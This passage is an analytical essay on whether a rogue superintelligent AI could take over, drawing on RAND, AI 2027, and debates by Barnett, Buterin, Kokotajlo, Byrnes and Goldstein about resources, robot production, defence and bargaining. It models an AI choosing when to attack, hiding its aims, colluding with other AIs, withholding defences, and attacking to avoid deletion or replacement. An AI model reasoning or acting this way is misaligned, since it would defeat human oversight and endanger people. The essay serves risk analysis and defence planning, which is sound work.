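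In laboratory work, people can have access to the knowledge they need and still fail at the task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a set of biology tasks. Half could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, and the other half had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, though the AI group got further on average through the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

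By contrast, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The contrast supports Grace's view that much of human ability isn't in the written record.

The trial doesn't measure what a superintelligence could do. The models sometimes recommended the wrong materials, which a better AI wouldn't do, and a rogue AI could hire skilled technicians instead of novices. The technicians would provide the labor and experience, but they would also have some idea of what they were making. Intelligence therefore reduces the physical work an AI needs done, but the AI still needs people to do it.

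### An early victory could destroy the victor

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing to a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. An essay from AI Impacts replies that the AI would then probably die too. Power stations need people to run them and factories to make their spare parts. The chips that AI runs on last perhaps five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Many steps depend on a few companies, whose engineers learn by apprenticeship and don't write everything down. Other firms have found this expertise difficult to copy.

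The essay considers three ways the AI might get around this problem. It might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but it couldn't be sure of succeeding without practice, and people would notice if it practised making chips. It might persuade or force the skilled workers to continue, but this would be harder than winning over a small group because there are many of them in many countries. Or it might not care about surviving. It would then be unlikely to want long-term control, though it could still be dangerous, as some human murderers are.

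A reader of the essay objected that it never seriously considers the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions, such as needing less. If chips fail at random after six years on average, a tenth would still work after 14 years and a hundredth after 28. A hundredth of the 2025 total could run about 3 million digital workers. The electricity supply would fail much sooner, probably within days in many places, but an AI could equip a few data centres with solar panels and batteries in advance. It would then have years, perhaps decades, to learn the missing skills with whatever robots it had.

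An AI that relied on intelligence to make up for missing material resources would be taking a gamble, though not a hopeless one. Its chances would depend mostly on how many capable robots it had. With a million, it could learn by trial and error, but with none, it couldn't build a chip factory however long it spent planning one.

RAND, an American research organisation, reached a related conclusion in its 2025 report on extinction risk, which Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tested this by trying to work out how an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They found that even all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They also found that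 engineered disease and the deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases were plausible threats, but immensely difficult to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat;
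3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to carry on without human support.

Superhuman intelligence would help most with persuasion and concealment. The second and fourth requirements depend on what the AI can physically control. Vermeer doesn't find this very comforting, since developers could create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

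RAND's test is also stricter than a takeover, because an AI could end human control of the future without finding the last 800,000 people. But the test is looser in another way, since an AI that killed nearly everyone would still have to keep functioning afterwards to take over.

An AI that depends on human workers, such as engineers, has a strong reason not to kill them, but it could still aim to rule them, as conquerors have usually done with populations they wanted to tax. The workers could strike or sabotage the machines, and the AI would need other people, or robots, to stop them.

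### How fast a robot economy could grow

The AI would stop depending on people once its robots could build and repair everything it used, including more robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI capable of every remote job could also operate a robot. This seems plausible for moving the robot's arms, but AI Impacts points out that having working hands doesn't enable most people to make a computer chip.

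Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, four-legged robot output every ten months, and arm output every eight years. Epoch AI trusts the humanoid trend less because it starts from very few robots. In comparable past emergencies, such as the mobilisation for the Second World War, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. A similar speed-up would cut the doubling time for four-legged robots to between five and eight months. These figures all assume that human engineers and workers run the factories.

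Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* estimates that a whole economy that reproduces itself could double its output about once a year if labour cost nothing. The estimate starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

Suppose, then, that a rogue AI controls 1 per cent of the world's industry, about as much as Spain has. The AI's part doubles every *D* years and the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. The AI's part catches up with the rest after

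ln 99 ÷ (ln 2 ÷ *D* − ln 1.03) years.

| Doubling time of the AI's industry | Time to grow from 1% to half of the total |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.4 years |
| 1 year | 7 years |
| 2 years | 14 years |
| 8 years | 80 years |

An AI's starting share of industry matters far less than how quickly its industry doubles. With a doubling time of one year, an AI that began with 0.01 per cent of industry would need 14 years instead of seven. Nobody has measured the doubling time for an economy without human workers.

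By the same calculation, people would have years to react. With annual doubling, the AI would still have only 13 per cent of industry after four years. An industrial base the size of Spain's, growing that fast and outside anyone's control, would be hard to miss. Humans could seize it, bomb it or refuse to sell it materials. If they had AI systems they could trust, they could also automate their own factories at the same rate, and the rogue AI's share would stay at 1 per cent.

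The example also assumes that a hundredth of the world's industry could work alone. It probably couldn't, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and 1 per cent of its factory could not make 1 per cent of those machines without the rest. The AI would have to control the whole supply chain, find a simpler way to make chips, or keep trading with people who might refuse.

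A rogue superintelligence might not have to build robots, because people are already building them. If output of humanoids kept doubling every six months, factories would make about a million in 2028. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay guessed that a million would be enough to replace human workers. If humanoid output instead grew at the slower rate for four-legged robots, it would reach a million a year around 2030. RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Their owners would already have bought them, trained them and put them to work in power stations.

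## Whether humans and the AI systems on their side could mount a common defence

The robots that a rogue AI might take over will belong to thousands of companies and governments that want different things. Premise (3) of the resource argument is that the people and institutions that hold the world's resources would act together, but many of them would prefer somebody else to pay for the defence, and a few might hope the AI wins. otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that an AI's owner might want it to take over, believing it would run the world better than people do.

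### Leaving it to others

Protection against a rogue AI is a collective-action problem. Countries would gain if they all contributed, but each does better by leaving the work to the rest, because a country that spends nothing is still safe if others stop the AI.

Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and cuts the world's expected losses by $100 billion. A country that bears 2 per cent of those losses would gain only $2 billion, so it won't pay for the measure by itself. In general, a country that bears a share *w* of the losses will pay for a measure by itself only if the benefit to the world is more than 1 ÷ *w* times the cost. The benefit must exceed 50 times the cost for the country in the example, but only four times the cost for a country that bears a quarter of the losses, which is roughly the United States' share of world output.

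The problem is therefore milder when a few large players hold most of the relevant resources, as in AI. Five companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A threat to everyone's survival also gives each government a huge stake of its own, so even a selfish government should spend a lot on defence if it believes the threat is real.

If one careless participant is enough to cause a disaster, large players can't prevent it alone, however careful they are. When ten developers each have an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping their AI under control, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60 per cent.

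### When states failed to combine

According to balance-of-power theory in international relations, when one state becomes strong enough to threaten the rest, the others ally to stop it. If states reliably did this, it would be good evidence for premise (3). But Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) argue in *The Balance of Power in World History* that nearly all the evidence for the theory comes from modern Europe and the twentieth-century world.

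Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, examined eight other groups of states across more than 2,000 years, and the theory did badly. The states of the ancient Middle East failed to combine effectively against Assyria, as did the Greek kingdoms against Rome and the warring states of China against Qin.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why alliances fail. A state far from the danger can leave the fighting to those nearby. A weak one may join the rising power, hoping for mild treatment or a share of the spoils. Leaders may also disagree about which rival is most dangerous, and the rising power can offer some of them separate deals. Qin conquered its six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. The last, Qi, stayed out of the war while the other five fell, and according to the traditional history its chief minister was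 taking bribes from Qin.

We can't infer from these cases how often alliances fail, because Wohlforth and colleagues were testing the claim that a balance always returns, which one clear exception is enough to refute. Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, concludes in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the evidence rules out the strong versions of the theory but may be consistent with a weak one.

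Jack Levy and William Thompson argue in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* that balance-of-power theory applies to Europe but not to the global system of sea powers, which are more interested in markets than in territory. A rogue AI that sold useful services and claimed no land might alarm people less than an invading army would. Even the European record is disputed. Whiteneck's *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* discusses research suggesting that European states did not balance against Napoleon between 1798 and 1813. Prussia and Austria even supplied troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812, and turned on him only after it had failed.

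Wohlforth and colleagues found that one state is likely to dominate when it can govern what it conquers well enough for each conquest to add to its power, and when no new great powers arrive from outside. An AI would meet the first condition better than any empire did. Assyria needed governors and garrisons, whereas an AI could run a copy of itself on a captured computer the same day. The second condition gives humans more hope, because developers keep releasing new AI systems, and each could act as a new power if it were independent of the rogue one.

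The comparison with ancient states may also overstate how divided people would be. A city that surrendered to Rome could usually expect to survive, while people who knew that an AI meant to kill them would have nothing to gain by surrendering. The AI would therefore have good reason to hide that aim, or to offer generous terms.

### The agreements of 2026

Governments and companies have begun to cooperate on AI safety, so far mostly through promises. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

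In November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China contain at least 84 per cent of the world's AI computing power, by the estimates given earlier. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

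This is roughly what the theory of collective action predicts. The signatories accepted measures that required little sacrifice, and none of these agreements commits a government to shutting down another country's rogue AI, or even its own. The shared alerts may be the most valuable part, because they could help every signatory detect an attack sooner.

But people cooperate much faster once an enemy has attacked. Winston Churchill had opposed Soviet communism for more than twenty years, yet he promised the Soviet Union help on the evening of the German invasion in 1941. Agreements made in calm times therefore probably understate how much governments would cooperate in an emergency, if it lasted long enough for them to act.

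### Whether other AIs would keep a rogue one in check

Humans may also have AI allies. The researcher Matthew Barnett gives two reasons to doubt that an AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The first is that trade would usually benefit an AI more than war. The second is that no single AI, or group acting as one, is likely to be able to take over while others have comparable power. Wealth among people, revenue among companies and power among nations are all unequally distributed, but one holder rarely has more than 80 per cent of the total. Barnett expects power among AIs to follow a similar pattern.

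Today's AIs can't merge into a single agent that pursues their combined aims. Barnett expects them to get gradually better at coordinating, so people would notice AIs acting more and more as a bloc and could respond before it became dangerous. He puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 per cent.

The 80 per cent figure depends on the area considered and the groups compared. No country has ever held that much of the world's power, but Rome and Qin came to dominate nearly all of the states around them. One of Barnett's readers suggested comparing species instead of nations, in which case humans hold almost all the power. The same reader doubted that people would act on a visible danger, since they have been slow to act on climate change.

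Barnett also argues that near-perfect coordination among AIs will come only after people have handed over control, so later and cleverer minds can deal with the problem. This may be a reasonable way to set priorities, but it doesn't support the resource argument, because humans would already have lost the control they were meant to defend.

Copies of one AI seem most likely to unite, because they share aims and flaws. Barnett replies that companies train their models separately and then adjust them for different jobs, so the AIs in use will vary. Even exact copies might not be allies, because if each wants itself to survive, they want different things, as identical twins do.

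In the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), abramdemski replied that separate companies offer less variety than they seem to, because even hundreds or thousands of them would use similar methods and data, and because text written by one AI can make another behave like it.

Suppose five companies each have a 30 per cent chance of making their AI loyal. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one AI will be loyal is 83 per cent. If all the results depend on the same flaw in the usual method, the chance is still 30 per cent, however many companies try.

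AIs with different aims might also cooperate because each could gain from removing humans. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. GideonF replied that if there were three, one might do better by helping humans defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 per cent of the future's resources. Thane Ruthenis objected that humans couldn't verify or enforce such a deal, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them.

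The AIs would have some of the same trouble trusting one another, since each could betray its partners after they won. They might be better than people at checking each other's intentions, but some methods of checking would help humans too. If AIs plotted over a channel that anyone could join, a human overseer could pose as an AI and ask about the plan.

### A scenario in which only one side advances

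The Vitalik in Kokotajlo's title is Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. His essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario, companies build superhuman AI in 2027. In the worse of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains the trust of governments, covers much of the planet with factories, and kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in mid-2030.

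Buterin objects that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are today. This is hard to reconcile with the scenario's own forecast that cancer and ageing will be cured by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

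Buterin's main example is protection against airborne disease. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that immediately told people they were infected might cut it another threefold, and strengthening the immune system might cut it another 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), and Buterin gives a range of 10- to 20-fold.

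He says this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. An outbreak shrinks if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Without any protection, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold cut would bring that to one or less. A tenfold cut, the bottom of his range, would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread among people with no immunity. If the tests failed to recognise a new disease, the other two measures would provide only a sixfold cut.

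Buterin doesn't think these measures would make people safe. He expects a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous in any case, but thinks that a high chance of partial failure could deter the AI from starting one. He also says that the defences would work only under three conditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them.
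2. Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defences and disable them at once.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks the first condition, on effective control, could go either way, depending on what governments buy in the next few years. He is more optimistic than most experts about the second. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws, but if everyone had one, developers would find the flaws before releasing their software. For the third, he wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and can warn them about manipulation. It might be enough for politicians, civil servants and programmers to have one.

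### Who would build the defences

In the bad ending of AI 2027, nobody ever learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. Kokotajlo argued that there would then be no loyal AI to put on people's devices. abramdemski added that AIs would develop all the new defensive technology, and in the scenario the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a defence threatened their plans, those AIs could deliberately fail to invent it or produce a poor version.

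Tom Davidson thought people might catch AIs withholding good ideas for defence. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI missed a good idea that the experts found, the company would have grounds for suspicion and could retrain it. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such an omission meant. He compared it to OpenAI's failure to adopt strong safeguards against concentrated power, which hasn't convinced most people that the company is malicious. Finnveden pointed out that a company's staff have far more power over their AI than a few outside critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this, but expected the company's leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to worry.

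abramdemski's objection is strong for inventions that people can't check, such as a new kind of vaccine designed by an AI. It is much weaker for air filters, which ordinary factories already make, and anyone with a particle counter can see whether a filter works.

But people might not bother to build defences. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. People often fail to act on known dangers until after a disaster, and sometimes not even then. This is a good objection to a forecast that defences will keep up by themselves, but Buterin mainly argues that people should build them. Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single strike.

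### When attack is cheaper than defence

Having AIs of equal ability on each side wouldn't guarantee a stalemate. The outcome would also depend on the offence-defence balance, *b*, which is the amount of resources a defender needs to cancel one unit used for attack. If *b* is 5, a defender needs five times the resources the attacker uses.

The attacker can also choose where to strike. If there are *k* kinds of attack, and the AI can put its one unit into any of them, defenders who don't know which it will choose need

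*k* × *b*

units to be safe. Suppose *k* is 5. If humans commit 99 units, they can cope with any *b* up to about 20. If they commit only a tenth of that, *b* has to be below 2. This assumes that no defence helps against more than one kind of attack, which is too pessimistic, since stored food would be useful after almost any disaster.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues that good AGIs (artificial general intelligences) could fail to protect people even if they were very powerful, for several reasons. Destroying things may be easier than protecting them. People may not trust a good AGI enough to let it do what is necessary, and it may lack resources. It may also have to prevent other people from building dangerous AGIs, which its owners might have no right to do.

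An out-of-control AGI can also steal, lie and start wars or pandemics, according to a passage Max Ra quotes from another work by Byrnes. It doesn't have to get many different people to agree, either. otto.barten and Martin describe how the law would limit a defending AI. One working as a private security guard could do little outside its clients' computers, and one working for the police would have to wait for a crime and stay within its own country's borders. A rogue AI could meanwhile spread to every machine it broke into. But a lawful defender can openly use public money, broadcast warnings and call on the army.

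Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He thinks the feasible options are extreme, such as using force to stop anyone from creating AGI, or letting a friendly AGI defend people in ways they can't overrule. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will carry them out. Relying on a friendly AGI in this way would also mean giving one AI control to stop another from taking it, which would count as a takeover by the definition used here if the control were lasting.

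Spreading advanced AI more widely, as Buterin favours, creates more potential defenders but also more potential threats. In *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, Seth Herd expects the number of AIs able to improve themselves to grow unless somebody prevents it, even if developers learn to make AIs obedient. If each owner has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of such an AI, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 10 per cent with ten owners and 63 per cent with a hundred.

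There is some reassuring historical evidence that new technology doesn't automatically favour attackers. The share of people who died in wars was about as high in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without an obvious rise in biological attacks. But death rates in war may mostly reflect how much suffering people will accept before they give up, and they have fluctuated widely. Human attackers have also had to protect themselves from their own weapons, whereas an AI with automated power stations wouldn't need to fear a disease.

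### What AI has done for each side

The best recent evidence comes from software, and some of it supports Buterin. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it found. Such proofs used to take a great deal of expert labour. The one for seL4, the operating-system core mentioned earlier, took 20 person-years.

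If such proofs become easy to produce, *b* for software could fall a lot, because attackers can't find a flaw that isn't there, however hard they look. But each proof covers only particular properties. For one library, Claude proved that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and their inputs stay below a set size. Millions of other programs have no proofs, and a proof about software doesn't stop an AI from tricking someone who has the password.

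The other evidence concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had told the US government about weaknesses their AIs had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They see no immediate threat to the public.

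These weaknesses could undo some of the proofs' benefit. A program can follow an encryption method perfectly and still be insecure because the method itself is weak. A weakness in the method would also affect every system that uses it, which makes it more valuable to an attacker than a bug in one program.

Defenders heard about these weaknesses early because the companies reported them, whereas a rogue AI that found one would keep it secret. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. That seems right for defence as well, because people can replace a weak method only if they know about it.

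Replacing a flawed security method can take years. In 2005, researchers found a theoretical weakness in SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that data are genuine, but major web browsers kept accepting website certificates based on it until 2017. AI could write the new software much faster, but somebody would still have to install it on old machines in hospitals and power stations.

### How far behind the defenders could be

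Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how much of a lead a rogue AI would need to win. Kokotajlo fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI would think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader. But he expects that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than three months, so the loyal AIs would probably be too far behind. Davidson replied that six months is short compared with the years it takes to build physical infrastructure.

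Both could be right, depending on the attack. Suppose an attack takes *A* months to prepare once the leading AI can design it. The defenders' AI reaches the same level *L* months later, and they then need *D* months to install a defence. They are in time if

*L* + *D* < *A*.

Slow construction raises *A*, as Davidson says, but it also raises *D*. Slower construction helps the defenders only if the attack requires more building than the defence. In AI 2027, at least two and a half years pass between the arrival of superhuman AI and the attack. A six-month lag would still leave at least two years to install defences, so halving the lag would make little difference. But if an attack took eight months to prepare and the defence took four to install, the defence would be ready in time with a three-month lag but not with a six-month one.

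The arguments need very different gaps between the best AI and the second-best:

| Argument | Gap it requires |
|---|---|
| Barnett: rival AIs prevent a takeover | No AI or united group has more than about 80% of all power, or four times as much as everyone else combined |
| Buterin: defences can keep up | The second-best AI can get defences installed before the best one attacks; no figure given |
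| Davidson: a moderate lag is acceptable | Six months or less |
| Kokotajlo: the leader would probably win | About six months; three would give more hope if one of the close rivals were loyal |
| abramdemski: the AIs would withhold the defences | None, if all the best AIs are on the same side |
| Byrnes: good AIs may fail to protect people | None, if attack is easy enough or people won't let the good AIs act |

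How far behind a lag of a few months leaves an AI depends on how fast AI is improving. In TasteVal, AI's efficiency at choosing experiments doubled every three months, so a three-month lag means half the leader's efficiency and a six-month lag means a quarter. If efficiency doubled every month instead, a six-month lag would mean one sixty-fourth. Anthropic and OpenAI both had cryptographic weaknesses to report in December 2026, which suggests that at least two companies are currently close together, though a burst of progress at one of them could change that.

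*L* is zero for defences that people already know how to build. People can install air filters, keep spare equipment offline and replace old encryption without a second-best superintelligence, and they can start before any superintelligence exists.

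## When an AI would attack, wait or bargain

People can use the time before an attack to build defences, but an AI can use it to gather resources, and the AI chooses the date. The outcome would depend on how resources are divided on that date, which may be very different from how they are divided today. Humans have about 2,000 times as much AI computing power as the escaped system described earlier. An AI that expected to narrow that gap would have no reason to attack while it was still so large.

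Waiting is also dangerous for the AI. Somebody may discover what it is planning, a rival may move first, or its owner may replace it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that software companies routinely replace old versions. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, which was less than two years old. Replacement would matter less to an AI whose successor had the same aims.

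### Choosing the moment

Suppose an AI cares only about winning control, so that defeat and shutdown are equally worthless to it. Its chance of winning is 5 per cent today and would rise as it gained resources. Each year there is a risk *h* that people discover or replace it first. If it waits *t* years and would then have a chance *w* of winning, its overall chance is

*w* × (1 − *h*)^*t*.

The chances in the second column are invented. They rise quickly at first, as they might if the AI's industry were doubling every year, and then level off.

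| Years of waiting | Chance of winning an attack then | Overall chance, *h* = 5% | Overall chance, *h* = 20% | Overall chance, *h* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | **5%** |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 13% | 3% |
| 3 | 40% | 34% | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 60% | 49% | **25%** | 2% |
| 5 | 70% | 54% | 23% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 75% | **55%** | 20% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 77% | 54% | 16% | 0.1% |

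The best choice in each column is in bold. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of winning by more than 1 ÷ (1 − *h*). With a yearly risk of 20 per cent, the chance has to rise by more than a quarter. A rise from 60 to 70 per cent isn't enough, so the AI attacks after four years, even though it has a 40 per cent chance of losing.

A greater risk of discovery makes the AI attack sooner, when it is less likely to win, which is better for humans overall. In the last column, humans face an attack immediately but lose only one time in twenty. In the third column, they have six years without an attack but then lose more than half the time.

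The AI could also give up on takeover and work within the law. If winning is worth 100 to it and a lawful future is worth *v*, it should attack only when its best overall chance of winning, in per cent, is greater than *v*. With a yearly risk of 20 per cent, it shouldn't attack if *v* is above 25. But if its owner is going to delete it tomorrow, *v* is zero, and even a 1 per cent chance of winning makes an attack worthwhile. Weakness alone therefore doesn't stop an AI from attacking. The blogger titotal describes an extreme case in which an AI values a galaxy so highly that it accepts odds of a million to one, but doubts that anyone will build an AI that single-minded.

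### Trade instead of war

Barnett doubts that an AI would attempt a takeover, partly because trade would usually benefit it more than war, even a war it could win. War uses up resources, and the AI might lose, whereas an AI that traded and obeyed the law could become very rich. Barnett adds that if people are easy to defeat, they also pose little threat, so the AI gains less by defeating them.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies to AI a standard argument about wars between states, set out by the political scientist James Fearon in 1995. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute a stock of resources, the AI would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a share *d* of the stock. On average, fighting would give the AI *p*(1 − *d*) and humanity (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful deal has an extra *d* to share out, and some division of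 it leaves both sides better off than fighting. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the stock, each expects 40 per cent from fighting, so any deal that gives the AI between 40 and 60 per cent is better for both.

The argument shows that a deal exists, but humans could still dislike its terms. If war would destroy a share *d* of everything, an AI that is certain to win expects 1 − *d* from fighting, so it will never accept a deal that leaves humans more than *d*. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of everything, humans might keep up to a fifth.

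That share shrinks if the prize is much larger than anything a war could damage. One of Barnett's readers pointed out that an AI planning to build on the scale of a solar system might consider 50 years of rebuilding on Earth negligible. *d* would then be tiny, and so would the largest share humans could hope to keep. Barnett has suggested that people could still be well off with 0.01 per cent of all resources. That may be true of an economy spread across many stars, but 0.01 per cent of the Earth's land is about the size of Montenegro. Housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh would take around 4 per cent of the land. The AI might also want Earth's resources most at the start, when it could use them to grow.

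The same reader thought Barnett was wrong about weak opponents. People who can't fight an AI can still build another one with different aims, which gives the first AI a reason to disarm them.

### Why a deal might fail

Wars happen even though deals exist, and Goldstein thinks two of the usual reasons would be unusually strong in a conflict with an AI.

One reason bargaining can fail is that the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake, the AI puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, and humans put theirs at 60 per cent. The AI won't accept less than 56 per cent of the total and humans won't accept less than 48 per cent, which adds up to 104 per cent, so no deal satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreement because nobody has fought such a war, scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of victory, and many people will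 assume that a machine can't beat them. Either side might also bluff. An AI could correct the humans' estimate by showing them what it can do, but if its best weapon works only in secret, revealing it would make it useless.

The balance of power may also change after the deal. In a simple example with two periods, each period has resources worth 1. The AI would have a 20 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period and an 80 per cent chance in the second. War destroys a tenth of the resources, and whoever wins in the first period keeps the rest in both periods.

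1. If humans fight at once, they expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in each period, or 1.44 in total.
2. If they wait, the AI could expect 0.72 from a war in the second period, so it will leave them at most 0.28.
3. Even if the AI gave them everything in the first period, they would have only 1.28 in total.

So humans fight at once, although both sides would prefer a deal in which the AI took less later. The AI can promise this, but nothing would make it keep the promise. An AI that sees this coming has a reason to hide how fast it is growing, or to strike first. According to Goldstein, Fearon argued that bargaining can cope with a gradual shift in power, which makes sudden jumps in AI ability especially dangerous. A deal about an off-switch has the same problem, because an AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute.

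A misaligned AI's advantage could also shrink over time. Another of Barnett's readers argued that people with powerful AI to help them would probably make fast progress on alignment, so a misaligned AI that ever had a large lead might expect to lose it and feel forced to use it quickly. A peaceful transfer of power would be hard to arrange in so short a time. If AIs could own property but not vote, and within a few years held more than 95 per cent of the world's capital, human governments would be strongly tempted to tax it away. Giving AIs votes might mean abandoning one person, one vote.

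Barnett agreed that this was a real problem, and more serious than the other arguments that AIs would take over violently. Barnett proposed giving AIs legal rights and building institutions flexible enough to absorb a shift in power. This weakens the original objection, which was a prediction about what AIs would choose to do, because it now depends partly on people changing their laws in time.

Goldstein limits the bargaining model to AIs with roughly human-level power. As the gap widens, the stronger side's losses from fighting approach zero, and so does its reason to make a deal. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Will AI and humanity go to war?* remarked that how ants might negotiate with humans is a small part of the ants' survival problem. A superintelligence with a few stolen machines on its first day would still have plenty of reason to bargain, but it might have none some years later.

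### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein describe the present legal position as a game in which each side can either attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. A human attack can be as simple as shutting the AI down or retraining it. They invented the payoffs, and only the order of the payoffs matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
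|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI gets more by attacking whether the humans attack (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000), and the same is true for the humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's sensible choice leaves both worse off. It assumes that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible, and chose these partly because they make peace hardest to achieve.

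They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damage, so that both sides gain from trade. By the numbers in the table, trade would have to add more than 2,000 to each side's peaceful payoff before an AI at peace had no reason to attack. Even then, each side would do better to attack if it expected the other to, so they would also need some trust.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises a similar game for giving each player only one turn, which leaves people no chance to show an AI that they are willing to cooperate. Repetition does make peace easier. With the payoffs above, if each side answered an attack by attacking in every later round, peace would hold as long as the chance of another round was at least one half. But the threat of retaliation works only against attacks that the victim survives, and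 a successful takeover would leave no later round in which to retaliate.

Rights also make deterrence possible, because they give an AI a valuable lawful future to lose. The threat of punishment can't change what an AI does if it already faces deletion. Suppose defences such as the ones Buterin recommends partly work, and cut an AI's chance of complete success from 90 to 70 per cent. That would deter an AI whose lawful future is worth 80 on the scale used earlier, but one whose lawful future is worth 50 would attack either way.

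A threat to shut an AI down deters it only if the AI believes that people will leave it running when it behaves. The threat also fails if the AI overestimates its chances of winning. It is weak against an AI whose desire for resources has no limit, because the modest amount it could acquire lawfully would be worth almost nothing to it compared with controlling all of them.

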